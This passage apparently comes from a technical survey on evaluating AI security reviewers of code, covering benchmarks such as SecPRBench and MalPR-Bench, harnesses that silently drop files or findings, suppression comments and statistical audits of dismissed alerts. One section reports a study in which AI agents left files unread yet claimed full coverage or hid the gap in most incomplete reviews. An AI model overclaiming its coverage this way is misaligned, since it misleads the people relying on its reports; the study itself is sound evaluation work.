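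A report can satisfy the verdict and location rules and still misidentify the flaw. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a nine-line change to the file-transfer program curl left the path of a network request pointing into memory that belongs to a connection. Once curl frees the connection, the pointer dangles, and using it is an error that attackers can sometimes exploit (CVE-2026-3805). All eight AI agents tested reported a problem in the right file, but four called it a memory leak, meaning memory that the program never frees, and three called it a logic bug. A location score would credit all of these reports, and a verdict score would credit any that blocked the change. A programmer who believed the leak reports would add code to free the memory, which would leave the dangling pointer in place.

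In a second case, the cause lay outside the changed lines. A change to Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly programs, made one function expect an index that counts only the tables a module defines itself. A caller that the change didn't touch still passed an index that also counts imported tables. Indexes start at 0, so if a module imports two tables and defines three, the caller passes 2 for the first table the module defines, but the function uses the third. A generic bounds warning on that call points to the right line, but a bounds check wouldn't help, because the wrong index can be within bounds.

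Location scores also depend on how near the reported lines must be to the actual flaw. Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, tested scanners on 108 vulnerabilities in 20 web applications. Codex Security with GPT-5.6 Sol named the right file for 80 of them. The main scoring rule generally requires a scanner to locate both the source and the sink to within two lines. Codex Security scored 34 under that rule and would have scored 71 with a tolerance of ten lines, because it typically reported a line somewhat above the dangerous call. Snyk's own analyser scored 89 under both tolerances. All the researchers work for Snyk, and their choice of tolerance affects the size of their product's lead.

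### Blocking a change for the wrong reason

*From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a correct verdict comes with a wrong diagnosis. Its benchmark, MalPR-Bench, has 89 vulnerable pull requests and 50 repaired ones. It scores the verdict, the identification of the target flaw and the supporting evidence separately. To identify a flaw, a review must state the affected behaviour, the missing or broken security condition and the consequence, so "authorization issue" alone does not count.

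They compared CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, with their own system, PRGuard, running on the model DeepSeek v4-pro. Both reviewed 31 of the vulnerable changes:

| Cases | CodeRabbit blocked | CodeRabbit identified the flaw | PRGuard blocked | PRGuard identified the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 incomplete fixes from project histories | 14 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 12 previously unknown flaws in production software | 10 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
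| All 31 | 24 | 16 | 22 | 22 |

Eight of CodeRabbit's 24 blocks were for something other than the target flaw. In one case, a new feature let users resume a saved run by supplying its identifier, without checking that the run belonged to their project. CodeRabbit blocked the change because of how the user's browser displayed a secret. Fixing only that would have left one project's conversations open to users of another.

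PRGuard's lead comes entirely from the twelve production flaws, which PRGuard itself had discovered when running on GPT-5.5. On the other 19 cases, the two systems identified the same number of flaws, and CodeRabbit more often blocked the merge with a correct diagnosis and sufficient evidence (12 cases to PRGuard's 9). The comparison is therefore weak evidence that PRGuard is the better reviewer. It does show that a reviewer can block a merge because of the wrong flaw, but six of the eight examples come from the same twelve production cases, so the true rate may be lower than a third.

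In 14 of the 31 cases, the flaw was a missing check. CodeRabbit blocked nine of these but identified the missing check in only three. There is no line of code to flag when a check is missing, so the reviewer has to work out that the code needs one, for example by finding a similar function that has it. CodeRabbit identified none of the seven flaws whose evidence was outside the files in the pull request.

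A verdict can also understate what a reviewer found. On 37 changes that visibly removed a protection, PRGuard with GPT-5.5 identified every flaw but blocked only 26. When Chen and colleagues ran PRGuard twice on 44 pull requests, its verdicts also changed more often than its identifications (up to 25% compared with about 7%).

### SecPRBench

Yang and colleagues score reviewers only on whether they identify the root cause. Their benchmark, SecPRBench, uses the real code changes that introduced 265 flaws, most of which they confirmed by replaying an exploit. The changes come from nine C, C++ and Rust projects: curl, FFmpeg, Firefox, FreeType, OpenSSL, Redis, SQLite, V8 and Wasmtime. The median change touches four files and 173 lines. Each change is paired with a version that includes the later fix.

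No program can check a written explanation, so a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, acts as judge. It works in three steps:

1. It reads a reference description of the flaw and writes down three to six conditions that distinguish this flaw from similar ones.
2. It checks whether any of the agent's findings meets these conditions.
3. It confirms that the flaw is still present in the code under review.

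Opus 5.5, the judge, is also one of the agents in the test, which could bias the results. When an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged the same reports, it agreed with Opus on 96.9% of the 2,143 that contained findings. Changing the judge altered the verdict on Opus's own reports in only seven tasks, four in Opus's favour and three against. The researchers also checked 50 verdicts by hand. Both judges were right in all 25 random cases where they agreed, and Opus was right in 21 of 25 selected cases where they disagreed. One disagreement concerned a report on the curl flaw by the model GLM 5.3, which had noticed that the path pointed into the connection's memory but concluded that this was a leak and only a potential hazard. Sonnet credited the report but Opus did not, and the researchers judged Opus to be correct.

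The audit is reasonably good but small. All 25 verdicts it checked were correct, but the judges could still be wrong in up to about 11% of the cases where they agree. Two models from the same company may also make the same mistakes.

| Agent | Flaws found (recall) | First finding was the right one | Findings per vulnerable change | Estimated cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 46–56% | 3.1 | $3.20 |
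| GPT-6 sol | 76.2% | 45–57% | 3.1 | $0.60 |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | 50–58% | 3.6 | $4.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 47–55% | 2.6 | $0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | 41–48% | 2.2 | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 55.8% | 44–46% | 1.7 | $0.74 |
| GPT-6 luna | 55.5% | 43–46% | 1.6 | $0.02 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 20–27% | 2.2 | $3.33 |

The GPT models ran in OpenAI's Codex CLI and the others in Claude Code, with different prompts, so the table compares combinations of model and harness. The differences among the top four are not statistically significant.

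The top four agents and the next three differ mainly on hard cases. Every agent except MiniMax M3 found at least 90% of the flaws that six or more of the other seven agents found. The top four found about half of the flaws that only one to three others found, while Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 sol and GPT-6 luna found 10% to 19% of them.

Agents that found more flaws generally filed more findings, although GLM 5.3 and MiniMax M3 each filed more than some agents with higher recall. A team that moved from GPT-5.6 sol to GPT-6 sol would see about 80% more flags on these changes. It would also catch 58 flaws that the older model missed, and miss four that the older model caught. Choosing the model with fewer flags would therefore mean choosing the one that finds fewer flaws. But a programmer who read only the first finding in each report might notice little difference, because the extra flaws may mostly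 appear further down the list.

All eight agents missed the same 23 flaws. Thirteen of these are logic errors, and nine are in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Average recall across the agents was 73% on memory-safety flaws and 52% on logic errors. It also fell from 70% for flaws involving one file to 39% for those involving five or more. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can rediscover real CVEs, also includes eleven CVEs that no model found, nine of them in C code.

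### The right file and the wrong flaw

The agents rarely overlooked the relevant code. Yang and colleagues sorted all 779 misses by how far the agent had got:

| What happened | Share of misses |
|---|---|
| The agent reported a different problem in a file that holds the flaw | 67.5% |
| It opened such a file but reported nothing at all | 21.6% |
| It reported problems only in other files | 9.4% |
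| It never opened such a file | 1.5% |

Scoring by location would exaggerate the agents' recall. Counting every finding in the right file would raise their average from 63% to about 88%, and GLM 5.3's recall from 75% to 98%. Reaching the right file is easy here because the diff almost always includes it.

The 67.5% figure depends on the judge, and the researchers didn't recheck those rejections. Some may be too strict, such as rejecting a correct answer for its wording, but in the disagreements checked by hand, the stricter verdict was not systematically wrong.

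### Why the repaired companions do not measure precision

On the repaired companions, the judge never ruled that an agent had detected the target flaw. The scoring rule guarantees almost the same result for any reviewer, because a finding earns credit only if it describes the target flaw and that flaw is present in the code. A repaired change no longer contains the flaw, so a correct judge rejects every finding, including one that wrongly claims the flaw is still there. The result is therefore not evidence that the agents' false positive rate is zero.

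A useful test would check only whether the reviewer reports the flaw that the repair removed, which SecPRBench doesn't record. Even that test would cover only one false alarm per change, while the agents averaged one to three findings per repaired change. Some of those findings may be real.

The companions provide some evidence that agents respond to repairs. Seven of the eight agents filed fewer findings after the repair, with drops of 4% to 31%. When an agent's only finding on the vulnerable version was correct, its report on the repaired version was empty 44% of the time, compared with 16% when that finding was wrong. The companions also show the weakness of location scoring, which would credit 75% of the reports on repaired code, not far below the about 88% on vulnerable code.

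MalPR-Bench can measure false blocks on its 50 repaired changes because each verdict is yes or no. PRGuard blocked five of them with GPT-5.5 and four with DeepSeek. But to measure precision, someone has to judge the individual findings. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) did this for 24 model configurations in one harness, using external confirmation. The share of false security reports ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 34.5% for MiniMax M3.

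In the project-scale results of Li and colleagues for Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, the agent with fewer flags did not find fewer real flaws on current projects:

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Known C and C++ flaws found, of 110 | 66 | 65 |
| Known Java flaws found, of 155 | 99 | 127 |
| Warnings on 24 current projects | 44 | 131 |
| Warnings judged real | 35 | 28 |

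On the 24 projects, Codex produced two thirds fewer warnings than Claude Code, but slightly more real ones. On the known Java flaws, it made 28 fewer detections. Codex may have produced fewer warnings because it investigated more before reporting, with 32 tool calls per warning compared with 21 for Claude Code.

Codex labelled the warnings, including its own. People checked a sample of the labels across all tools and found 94% correct, but an agent may still be lenient towards its own arguments.

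### Fewer findings from the same model

Yang and colleagues also ran two of the models in harnesses built for security work. This is close to a direct test of what fewer flags mean, because the model and the code changes stay the same:

| Model and harness | Findings per vulnerable change | Flaws found | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 sol, Codex CLI | 1.7 | 148 of 265 (55.8%) | $0.74 |
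| GPT-5.6 sol, Codex Security | 1.2 | 126 of 265 (47.5%) | $3.74 |
| Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 2.5 | 192 of 260 (73.8%) | $0.35 |
| Opus 5.5, Anthropic's Defending Code harness | 8.4 | 212 of 260 (81.5%) | $3.65 |

(The costs are means for GPT-5.6 sol and medians for Opus 5.5. The Defending Code harness failed to complete five of the 265 pairs.)

Codex Security filed about 30% fewer findings than the plain Codex CLI, and its recall was 8.3 points lower, at five times the cost. It missed 31 flaws that the CLI found, and for 21 of them it filed no finding at all. It also found nine that the CLI missed. The shorter reports therefore left out real flaws. The researchers ran Codex Security as a scan of the diff, without long builds or tests, so the result may not apply to the full product, which tries to reproduce a flaw before reporting it.

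Whether fewer findings justify missing more flaws depends on how rare vulnerable changes are. On the 265 vulnerable changes, Codex Security reported roughly 130 fewer findings than the CLI and identified 22 fewer flaws, a reduction of about six findings per missed flaw. Suppose one change in a hundred is vulnerable and harmless changes draw as many findings as the repaired companions did, which was 1.2 per change from the CLI and 0.9 from Codex Security. Codex Security would then report about 360 fewer findings for each additional flaw it missed. At 15 minutes per finding, that would save 90 hours of work, which some teams might accept in exchange for missing a minor flaw but not a serious one. This estimate is rough, and it treats all the avoided findings as worthless, though some may be real vulnerabilities that aren't in the reference.

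Defending Code raised recall by 7.7 points but more than tripled the number of findings. It produced about 1,500 extra findings for 20 extra flaws, or 77 for each. It found all ten concurrency flaws, while no agent without it had found more than six. It also found six of the 23 flaws that all eight agents had missed, but the reports that identified them each contained 14 to 32 findings. Its first finding was right no more than 55% of the time, the same upper limit as for Opus in Claude Code, so a programmer who stopped after the first finding might not benefit from the higher recall.

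Prompts and budgets differed along with the harnesses, so neither comparison isolates a cause. Tal and colleagues isolated the effect of the instructions by changing nothing else. Claude Code's built-in security review excludes one type of denial of service and reports two other types of flaw only when the model is extremely confident. Opus 5 found 9 of the 20 flaws in those categories with these rules and 16 with a general audit prompt.

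### Several flaws in one file

SecPRBench scores one flaw per task. Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Bugs*, tested what happens when a file has more. They had a language model plant one, three, five or nine types of weakness in source files from GitHub, then asked five models to list every type present. Recall fell steeply as the number rose, an effect they call count bias. The results for C were:

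| Planted weaknesses per file | Recall, Llama-3.3-70B | Recall, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 90% |
| 3 | 62% | 53% |
| 5 | 54% | 40% |
| 9 | 46% | 30% |

Between the first row and the last, the weaknesses Llama reported per file rose from 0.9 to 4.2, while those it missed rose from 0.06 to 4.8. The number of flags therefore understates how much worse the worst files are. *MultiVulnBench*, a larger study by Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues, reports the same pattern in 20,000 files. When each file had nine weaknesses, every model gave a complete and correct list for fewer than one file in ten.

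The size of the effect is uncertain. Precision was almost exactly 100% in nearly every test, which is surprising for models reading ordinary GitHub code that may contain weaknesses of its own. In the 2025 paper, Mistral's Python results are identical to its C results to four decimal places, so one set is probably a copying error. Python was also an exception to the trend, with Llama's recall rising from 51% to 59%. Gupta and colleagues found that some sets of files contained too little variety in weakness types, which inflated scores. The models are also old, and the prompt asked for a bare list of CWE numbers, which gave them little room to search carefully.

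Amro and Alalfi (2025), in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, submitted seven collections of deliberately vulnerable code to the preview version of the tool, which made fewer than 20 comments in total, mostly about spelling and style. On a version of Wireshark full of planted flaws, it reported having reviewed 878 of 898 files and made no comments. On a vulnerable web service, it made no comments the first time and seven when asked again. Pull requests with hundreds of files are unusual, and the product has changed since, so these results are only a historical baseline, but they do show that a count of reviewed files is not evidence that a reviewer analyzed them well.

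### Known flaws and ordinary changes

Like other datasets of known vulnerabilities, SecPRBench leaves out flaws that people caught before merge and flaws that nobody has found yet, so recall on all newly written flaws could be higher or lower than 78%. The benchmark also includes vulnerable tasks by design, so it can't show how often ordinary changes are vulnerable or how many flaws a reviewer would prevent in a year.

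The training data of Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.6 extends to June 2026, when the newest fixes in the benchmark were made public, so it may include the answers. Yang and colleagues compared the performance of five other models on flaws fixed before and after their training data ended. Four did worse on the later flaws, by roughly 7 to 10 points, but the samples were too small to rule out chance.

The nine projects are also mostly systems software, while many companies mainly write web services with their own rules about who may see what. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) built a test from flaws at their employer, Airbnb. They took confirmed flaws from bug bounty reports, penetration tests and internal reports, and traced 40 of them to the pull requests that introduced them. Many of them would never get a CVE. A large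 share concerned authorisation, partly because the company's testers tend to find that kind of flaw.

The best agent, using GPT-5.5, found 57% of the 40 flaws (95% confidence interval: 42% to 72%). Its recall on Airbnb's future pull requests may be lower, because this result came after a round of automatic prompt improvement, which can fit a prompt too closely to the test cases.

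## Vulnerabilities lost inside the tool or hidden by suppression comments

When a reviewer reports nothing, the code may be clean, or the model may have read a vulnerability without recognising it, as agents often did on SecPRBench. The harness may also have lost the vulnerability by never giving the model the code or by deleting the finding afterwards. Evron (2026) points out in *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* that the report usually looks the same in all of these cases.

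Evron examined 12 open-source harnesses, including OpenAnt and raptor, which Evron helps maintain. For each harness, Evron read the source code of every processing stage and ran some stages on planted inputs without the model. Evron found 13 kinds of step that can lose a real vulnerability. All of them are in the harness, so a better model wouldn't remove them.

### Where harnesses lose vulnerabilities

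Harnesses lose many vulnerabilities when selecting which code to analyse. Models are expensive to run, so harnesses cut the code down first. OpenAnt removes 96.4% of functions before any model runs.

The rules that decide what to skip are often simple text matches. Six of the harnesses select files by extension, at least in some modes, so a deployment script with no extension never reaches the model. Ai-sast, from the carmaker Rivian, skipped any path that contained certain keywords, including "log", which also excluded auth/login.py. Claude Code Security Review dropped a file's entire change if "@generated" appeared anywhere in it, even if a person had written the file.

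A harness can also read a file and wrongly classify its code as unreachable, meaning that it never runs. OpenAnt started from known entry points, such as web routes, and followed the function calls from there. But some code starts in other ways, such as a background task or a function that a cloud service calls directly. OpenAnt's list of entry points left out several common types, so it discarded the code that starts in those ways.

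Pull request scans can also miss vulnerabilities caused by deleting a file. Vercel's harness, deepsec, selected files that a change had added, modified, renamed or copied, but not deleted ones. If a change deleted the file that held a permission check, deepsec would not scan the untouched files that relied on that check.

Scan limits have a similar effect. OpenAnt's option to analyse only the highest-priority code dropped the rest without notice. Claude Code Security Review fetched a list of only the first 100 changed files, but this matters only in a fallback mode for very long prompts, because the tool normally gets the full diff separately.

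Other losses happen after the model has found the flaw:

- Failed double-checks. Raptor downgraded findings that nothing but the model supported. Its built-in pre-check covered only C, C++ and Python, so a correct report of SQL injection in PHP could disappear unless another engine or a known project rule backed it up. If the model had been less sure and called the code "suspicious", raptor would have reported it. Ai-sast accepted a finding only if the model's reply began with "TRUE", so a reply that began "This is a real vulnerability" would have counted as no finding.
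- Stale caches. Raptor reused a stored verdict whenever it was about to send the model an identical request. The verdicts never expired, and the stored key didn't include raptor's version, so an old "clean" verdict could outlast an update to the harness. VulnHunter, from the bank Capital One, had a resume option that skipped every repository with an existing results file, even if the code had changed.
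- Old verdicts that override new ones. Tools match new findings to earlier ones because users would otherwise see duplicates, as GitHub warns in its documentation on uploading results. Deepsec matched findings by type and title, and the earlier status won. If a programmer marked a flaw as fixed and a later change brought it back, deepsec left it out of the report.

Some checks never ran at all. Raptor came with eight documented CodeQL queries that no scan used.

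### Silent and disclosed drops

Skipping code is often reasonable, so Evron asks whether the user can tell that it happened. The test has two steps:

1. Collect everything the user receives: the report, the pull request comment, the exit status, and any file that the documentation describes as an output. Console messages and internal logs don't count.
2. Look for the lost item by name, or for a count of skipped items that changed because of the loss and that the user can connect to it. If neither is there, the drop is silent.

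VVAH, a harness from Visa, passes this test when it skips test directories. If a repository has one file in a directory called "tests", VVAH doesn't analyse the file, but its report includes the entry "excluded.dirs: {tests: 1}". A reader who knows that the application uses code from that directory can see the problem and change the setting.

OpenAnt failed the test when it skipped a file with no extension. If a repository had eight source files, one of them without an extension, the results would list a total of seven, and a reader couldn't tell from that number that a file was missing. OpenAnt printed a count of skipped files only to the terminal's error output, which someone reading the report doesn't see.

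Evron's study is good evidence that silent drops happen, but it did not measure how often they lose vulnerabilities in ordinary repositories. Six of the 13 kinds of drop occurred silently in only one harness. Evron also ran the file-selection stages without a model, and an agent that can search the repository might find a skipped file on its own. The maintainers of OpenAnt and raptor have since fixed the problems, and Rivian reports fixes too.

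A team can test its own harness without labelled data. Evron suggests making a change that doesn't affect what the program does, such as moving a file or renaming a function, and checking that the findings stay the same.

### Files that the agent never opens

AI agents that choose which files to read can miss code even if the harness drops nothing. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on five tasks that involved reviewing sets of files. Three of the tasks involved code, including a security audit of a billing service. The files always fitted within the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

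The researchers used each agent's tool-call log to work out which files it had read, counting a file as read if the agent saw even one line unique to it. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 reviews. In 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, the final report either claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap.

Agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when they had seen all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't. Agents on SecPRBench rarely failed to open the right file because the diff pointed them to it. Unread files are therefore probably a bigger problem in scans of whole repositories.

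The 67.9% figure comes from large sets of files with scattered evidence, which Smyth and colleagues chose partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so it isn't an estimate for everyday reviews. But the results are a good reason for the harness to calculate coverage figures from its record of tool calls rather than take them from the agent's own summary.

### Suppression comments

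Programmers can also hide warnings themselves, because many analysers ignore a line that carries a special comment, such as "# nosemgrep" for Semgrep. Cisco's ai-deep-sast, a harness built on Semgrep, flags the Python line "return eval(data)", which can run an attacker's text as code. Adding the comment removes the flag, and Evron found that the harness's reports didn't mention or count the suppression.

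A suppression may be justified when someone writes it but later become unnecessary. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, found 7,357 suppressions in 46 popular Python projects that use the analyser Pylint. They checked 1,873 suppressions in ten of the projects, using a Pylint option that lists suppressed warnings, and found that 952 (50.8%) hid nothing. For example, a programmer might suppress a warning about a class name, later correct the name, and forget to delete the comment.

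Xiong and Zhang cite this figure and add that such suppressions may "mask future legitimate vulnerabilities". The original study only weakly supports this. Hu and colleagues followed 1,537 suppressions through the projects' histories and found 59 that came to hide more warnings than before, at least 184 in total. Only six of the 59 had been useless at some point and then started hiding something. Hu and colleagues also counted warnings of every kind, not vulnerabilities, and only 0.5% of the 7,357 suppressions concerned security. Neither of the two examples they describe in detail is a security flaw.

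Suppressions that cover a whole file look more dangerous than useless ones, since they account for 34 of the 59 cases in which a suppression began to hide more warnings. One comment on line 15 of a test file originally hid three warnings. It later hid 56 more, all at least 264 lines further down, where the programmer could easily have forgotten about it. In 36 of the 59 cases, one person had edited the file when the suppression appeared and another when it began to hide more.

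These counts are probably too low. The method detects only a rise in the number of hidden warnings, so it misses a new warning that replaces an old one. It also leaves out suppressions in configuration files, which 26 of the 46 projects use.

Many suppressions hide warnings that are correct. Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023), in *Quieting the Static*, examined samples from Java projects that use FindBugs or its successor, SpotBugs:

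| Reason for the suppression | In configuration files (368) | In the code (340) |
|---|---|---|
| The analyser was simply wrong | 5% | 4% |
| The analyser's assumptions didn't fit the code, or the fix wasn't worth the effort | 40% | 34% |
| The warning was correct, but nobody had fixed the problem | 27% | 34% |
| The code was a test or outside the scope of the analysis | 28% | 27% |

Security warnings made up only 4% of the suppressions in configuration files. Few projects used the security plugin, so there may have been few security warnings to suppress. Liargkovas and colleagues take the low share as a sign that developers treat security warnings more seriously than other warnings, but they didn't count how many the analysers raised.

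OASIS's *Static Analysis Results Interchange Format (SARIF) Version 2.1.0* (2019), a common file format for analysers' results, gives tools a standard way to record suppressions. In a copy of its schema on Hugging Face, a suppression record has fields for where the suppression is stored, whether someone has accepted it, and the reason for the suppression. The record helps only if the next tool reads it. A user, tdonaworth (2022), reported in *upload-sarif@v2 Doesn't support suppressions property in Sarif files* that Semgrep marked silenced findings as suppressed but GitHub's upload step didn't support the mark.

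Useless suppressions are easier to find. Pylint has an option to report them, though it was off by default when Hu and colleagues wrote. JetBrains' *Redundant suppression* documents a similar check in the company's programming tools, and PVS-Studio's *Comments that outlived errors* (2026) describes one in another analyser.

### What a report should count

Most of these losses would be visible if tools accounted for every file and every preliminary finding, meaning a suspected flaw that the model or analyser has recorded but the user may never see:

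files in the repository = files examined + files skipped

preliminary findings = flags shown + findings dismissed + findings suppressed

The report should also give a reason for each skip and dismissal, including cases where the tool merges a finding into an old record. If the two sides don't match, the tool has lost something.

The totals on the left must come from outside the step that might lose items. If a harness ignores files without an extension and also supplies the total, it will report that it examined seven files out of seven when there are actually eight. The version control system can provide a complete list of files. The harness should also count model replies before parsing them and record unreadable ones as "not analysed". For a pull request, the right total is harder to define because a change can make an untouched file unsafe.

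Suppose a team's reviewer used to show 60 flags on a repository of 2,000 files and now shows 30. These invented figures give four possible explanations:

| | Files examined | Preliminary findings | Dismissed | Suppressed | Flags shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,900 | 150 | 80 | 10 | 60 |
| Lower scan limit | 1,100 | 82 | 42 | 10 | 30 |
| Stricter filter | 1,900 | 150 | 110 | 10 | 30 |
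| More suppression comments | 1,900 | 150 | 80 | 40 | 30 |
| Fewer preliminary findings | 1,900 | 90 | 50 | 10 | 30 |

The team couldn't tell the four explanations apart using only the last column. The other columns show that the first three give no reason to think the code is safer. The fourth is still ambiguous, since the code may have improved or the model may have become worse at recognising flaws.

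An agent can cover all the code and still judge it poorly. In Smyth and colleagues' tests, agents missed 32.4% of the planted defects in reviews where they had opened every file. Part of the problem was shallow reading, as agents read less than half of the lines in 17.8% of those reviews. Counting lines instead of files would reveal shallow reading, but agents also missed about a sixth of the defects whose evidence they had read in full.

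A more extreme example is the early version of Copilot code review that Amro and Alalfi tested, which reported reviewing nearly every file but found almost nothing. It did list the files it skipped and give reasons. In a vulnerable Android app, it skipped AndroidManifest.xml, which declares the app's permissions, because it didn't support that file type. Copilot's chat feature found vulnerabilities in the same file when the researchers asked it to, so the list could have led a user to them. GitHub also lets organisations exclude files from Copilot's reviews, and a full list would include those too.

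The recorded reason for a dismissal can also be wrong, as it was for the Android audio driver bug, which Li and colleagues matched to a vendor patch. A count of dismissals would have included that bug, but finding the mistake required re-examining the code.

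## Checking samples of what the reviewer dismissed

Most teams check only the flags the reviewer shows them, so every vulnerability they confirm is one it reported. They therefore record no false negatives, and recall appears to be 100%. Medical researchers call this verification bias.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example from cancer screening. A scan is abnormal for 100 of 500 patients. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But the 40 biopsies represent 400 patients, so the 5 cancers represent about 50. Scaling up the abnormal group in the same way gives about 67 cancers, so the scan detected about 67 of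 117, or 57%.

The correction Begg and Greenes published in 1983 assumes that only the test result affects who gets checked, so that the choice is random among people with the same result, as de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) explain in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*. Doctors often can't meet this condition, because they can't ethically order a risky procedure for a random healthy patient. A software team can meet it by checking a random sample of dismissed alerts.

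Verification bias does not distort precision under the same condition. A team can therefore get a correct precision and a badly wrong recall from the same data. Verification bias is common in medicine. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major journals. Research on static analysers often doesn't measure recall at all. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* found 182 papers that counted detections to show a tool works, but only 39 that reported recall.

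### An audit of 10,000 alerts

Suppose an alert filter receives 10,000 alerts and keeps 2,000. People check all of these and find that 600 are real. They then pick 400 of the 8,000 dismissed alerts at random and find 12 real ones. Each audited alert stands for 20 dismissals, so:

real alerts dismissed ≈ 8,000 × 12 / 400 = 240

retention ≈ 600 / (600 + 240) = 71%

Without the audit, retention would have looked like 100%. Adding the 12 alerts to the total without weighting them would give 600 / 612, or 98%, and would repeat the mistake that produced the 91% in the cancer example.

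The estimate of 240 depends on which 400 alerts the team sampled. A 95% confidence interval for the share of dismissed alerts that are real runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%, or 138 to 414 alerts. This puts retention between 59% and 81%. The range is wide, but all of it is below 90%, so the team can reject the filter if it requires 90% retention, as Tencent does.

At 15 minutes per alert, the audit takes 100 hours. Auditing four times as many alerts would take 400 hours. If the same share were real, the interval would be roughly half as wide, running from 182 to 316 real alerts dismissed.

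Vendors sometimes describe a sample as having "a margin of error of ±5% at a 95% confidence level". *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), a critique of how lawyers' search tools get evaluated, points out that this just means a random sample of 385. With 8,000 dismissals, five percentage points is 400 alerts, more than the 240 that the team is trying to estimate. The actual margin is narrower when few of the dismissed alerts are real, but each percentage point is still 80 alerts.

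Small audits also tend to make the filter look better than it is. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) considers a search that returns 1,000 of the 4,000 relevant documents in a collection, a recall of 25%. If people check 100 of the documents it returned and 100 of the 100,000 it left out, the average estimate of recall is 31%. About one time in twenty, the sample of left-out documents contains no relevant ones, and recall appears perfect. Webber notes that people who evaluate their own search tools this way have an incentive to check fewer documents. Publishing a confidence interval removes most of that incentive, because the interval gets wider as the sample shrinks.

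### When the audit finds nothing

If a share p of the dismissed flags are real vulnerabilities, the chance that a random sample of n contains none of them is about (1 − p)ⁿ. It falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after a sample with no real vulnerabilities, the team can be 95% confident that the true share is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Li and colleagues' filter lost none of 40 bugs, so the upper limit on its loss rate is 3/40, or 7.5% (an exact calculation gives 7.2%). If the audit of 400 dismissals had found no real alerts, up to 0.75% of the 8,000 dismissals, or 60 alerts, could still have been real, and the team could claim only that the reviewer retained at least 91% of real alerts. To claim 95%, the team would need to find none in a sample of about 760.

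The same method is much harder to apply to code that nobody has flagged, because vulnerabilities are rarer there. If a reviewer has found 50 vulnerable functions in a program and missed another 50 among 100,000 unflagged functions, its recall is 50%. A random sample of 400 unflagged functions has an 82% chance of containing no vulnerable ones, in which case estimated recall is 100%. If the sample contains one, it represents an estimated 250 missed ones, and estimated recall drops to 17%. Finding more than one lowers the estimate further, so no sample of this size can give an estimate close to 50%.

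Real medical studies have this problem too. Cronin and Vickers describe a study of a cervical cancer test in which 122 of 435 women had the definitive examination. The study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because none of the examined women with a negative test had the disease. If one of them had had it, the figure would have fallen to 70%.

The next table shows how quickly the required sample grows. The middle column gives the number of functions a team would have to check, without finding a vulnerable one, to rule out a higher share of vulnerable functions. The last column gives the sample size at which a team should expect to find 12 vulnerabilities, as in the audit of dismissals.

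| Share of functions that are vulnerable | Clean sample needed | Sample for 12 expected finds |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100 | 400 |
| 0.5% | 600 | 2,400 |
| 0.05% | 6,000 | 24,000 |

The researchers in Risse and colleagues' study needed about half an hour per function to decide whether it was vulnerable. At that speed, 24,000 functions would take 12,000 hours. Auditors of unflagged code also have no alert indicating what to look for. De Groot and colleagues describe the same difficulty in cancer studies, where doctors can biopsy a spot on a scan but have no target if the scan is clear.

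### Sampling the riskier dismissals more heavily

A team can learn more in the same number of hours by dividing the dismissed alerts into groups, or strata, and checking a larger share of the alerts in the groups most likely to contain real vulnerabilities. The team can group alerts by weakness type, since Xiong and Zhang's filter dismissed most real weak-hash alerts but almost no real SQL injections. It can also group them by whether the filter gave the same verdict each time it ran.

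Within each stratum the team still chooses at random, and each audited alert gets a weight equal to the size of the stratum divided by the number of alerts checked in it. Here is an invented audit of the same 8,000 dismissals:

| Stratum | Dismissed | Checked | Weight | Real in sample | Estimated real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter's verdict varied between runs | 800 | 100 | 8 | 20 | 160 |
| Verdict stable, code handles outside input | 2,400 | 150 | 16 | 3 | 48 |
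| Everything else | 4,800 | 150 | 32 | 1 | 32 |
| Total | 8,000 | 400 | | 24 | 240 |

The estimate is again 240, but its standard error falls from about 68 alerts to about 53. A simple random audit would need about 670 alerts to match that precision. Without the weights, finding 24 real alerts in 400 would give an estimate of 480 real dismissals, twice the weighted estimate, because the team deliberately sampled more heavily where real alerts were common.

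*Bayesian Stratified Sampling to Assess Corpus Utility* used this approach to estimate the share of useful documents in a US government collection. The estimate, based on reading 200 documents, was 91% to 93%, a much tighter range than an unstratified sample would have given. Part of that precision came from the researchers' prior expectations about each stratum, so a team with inaccurate expectations would do less well.

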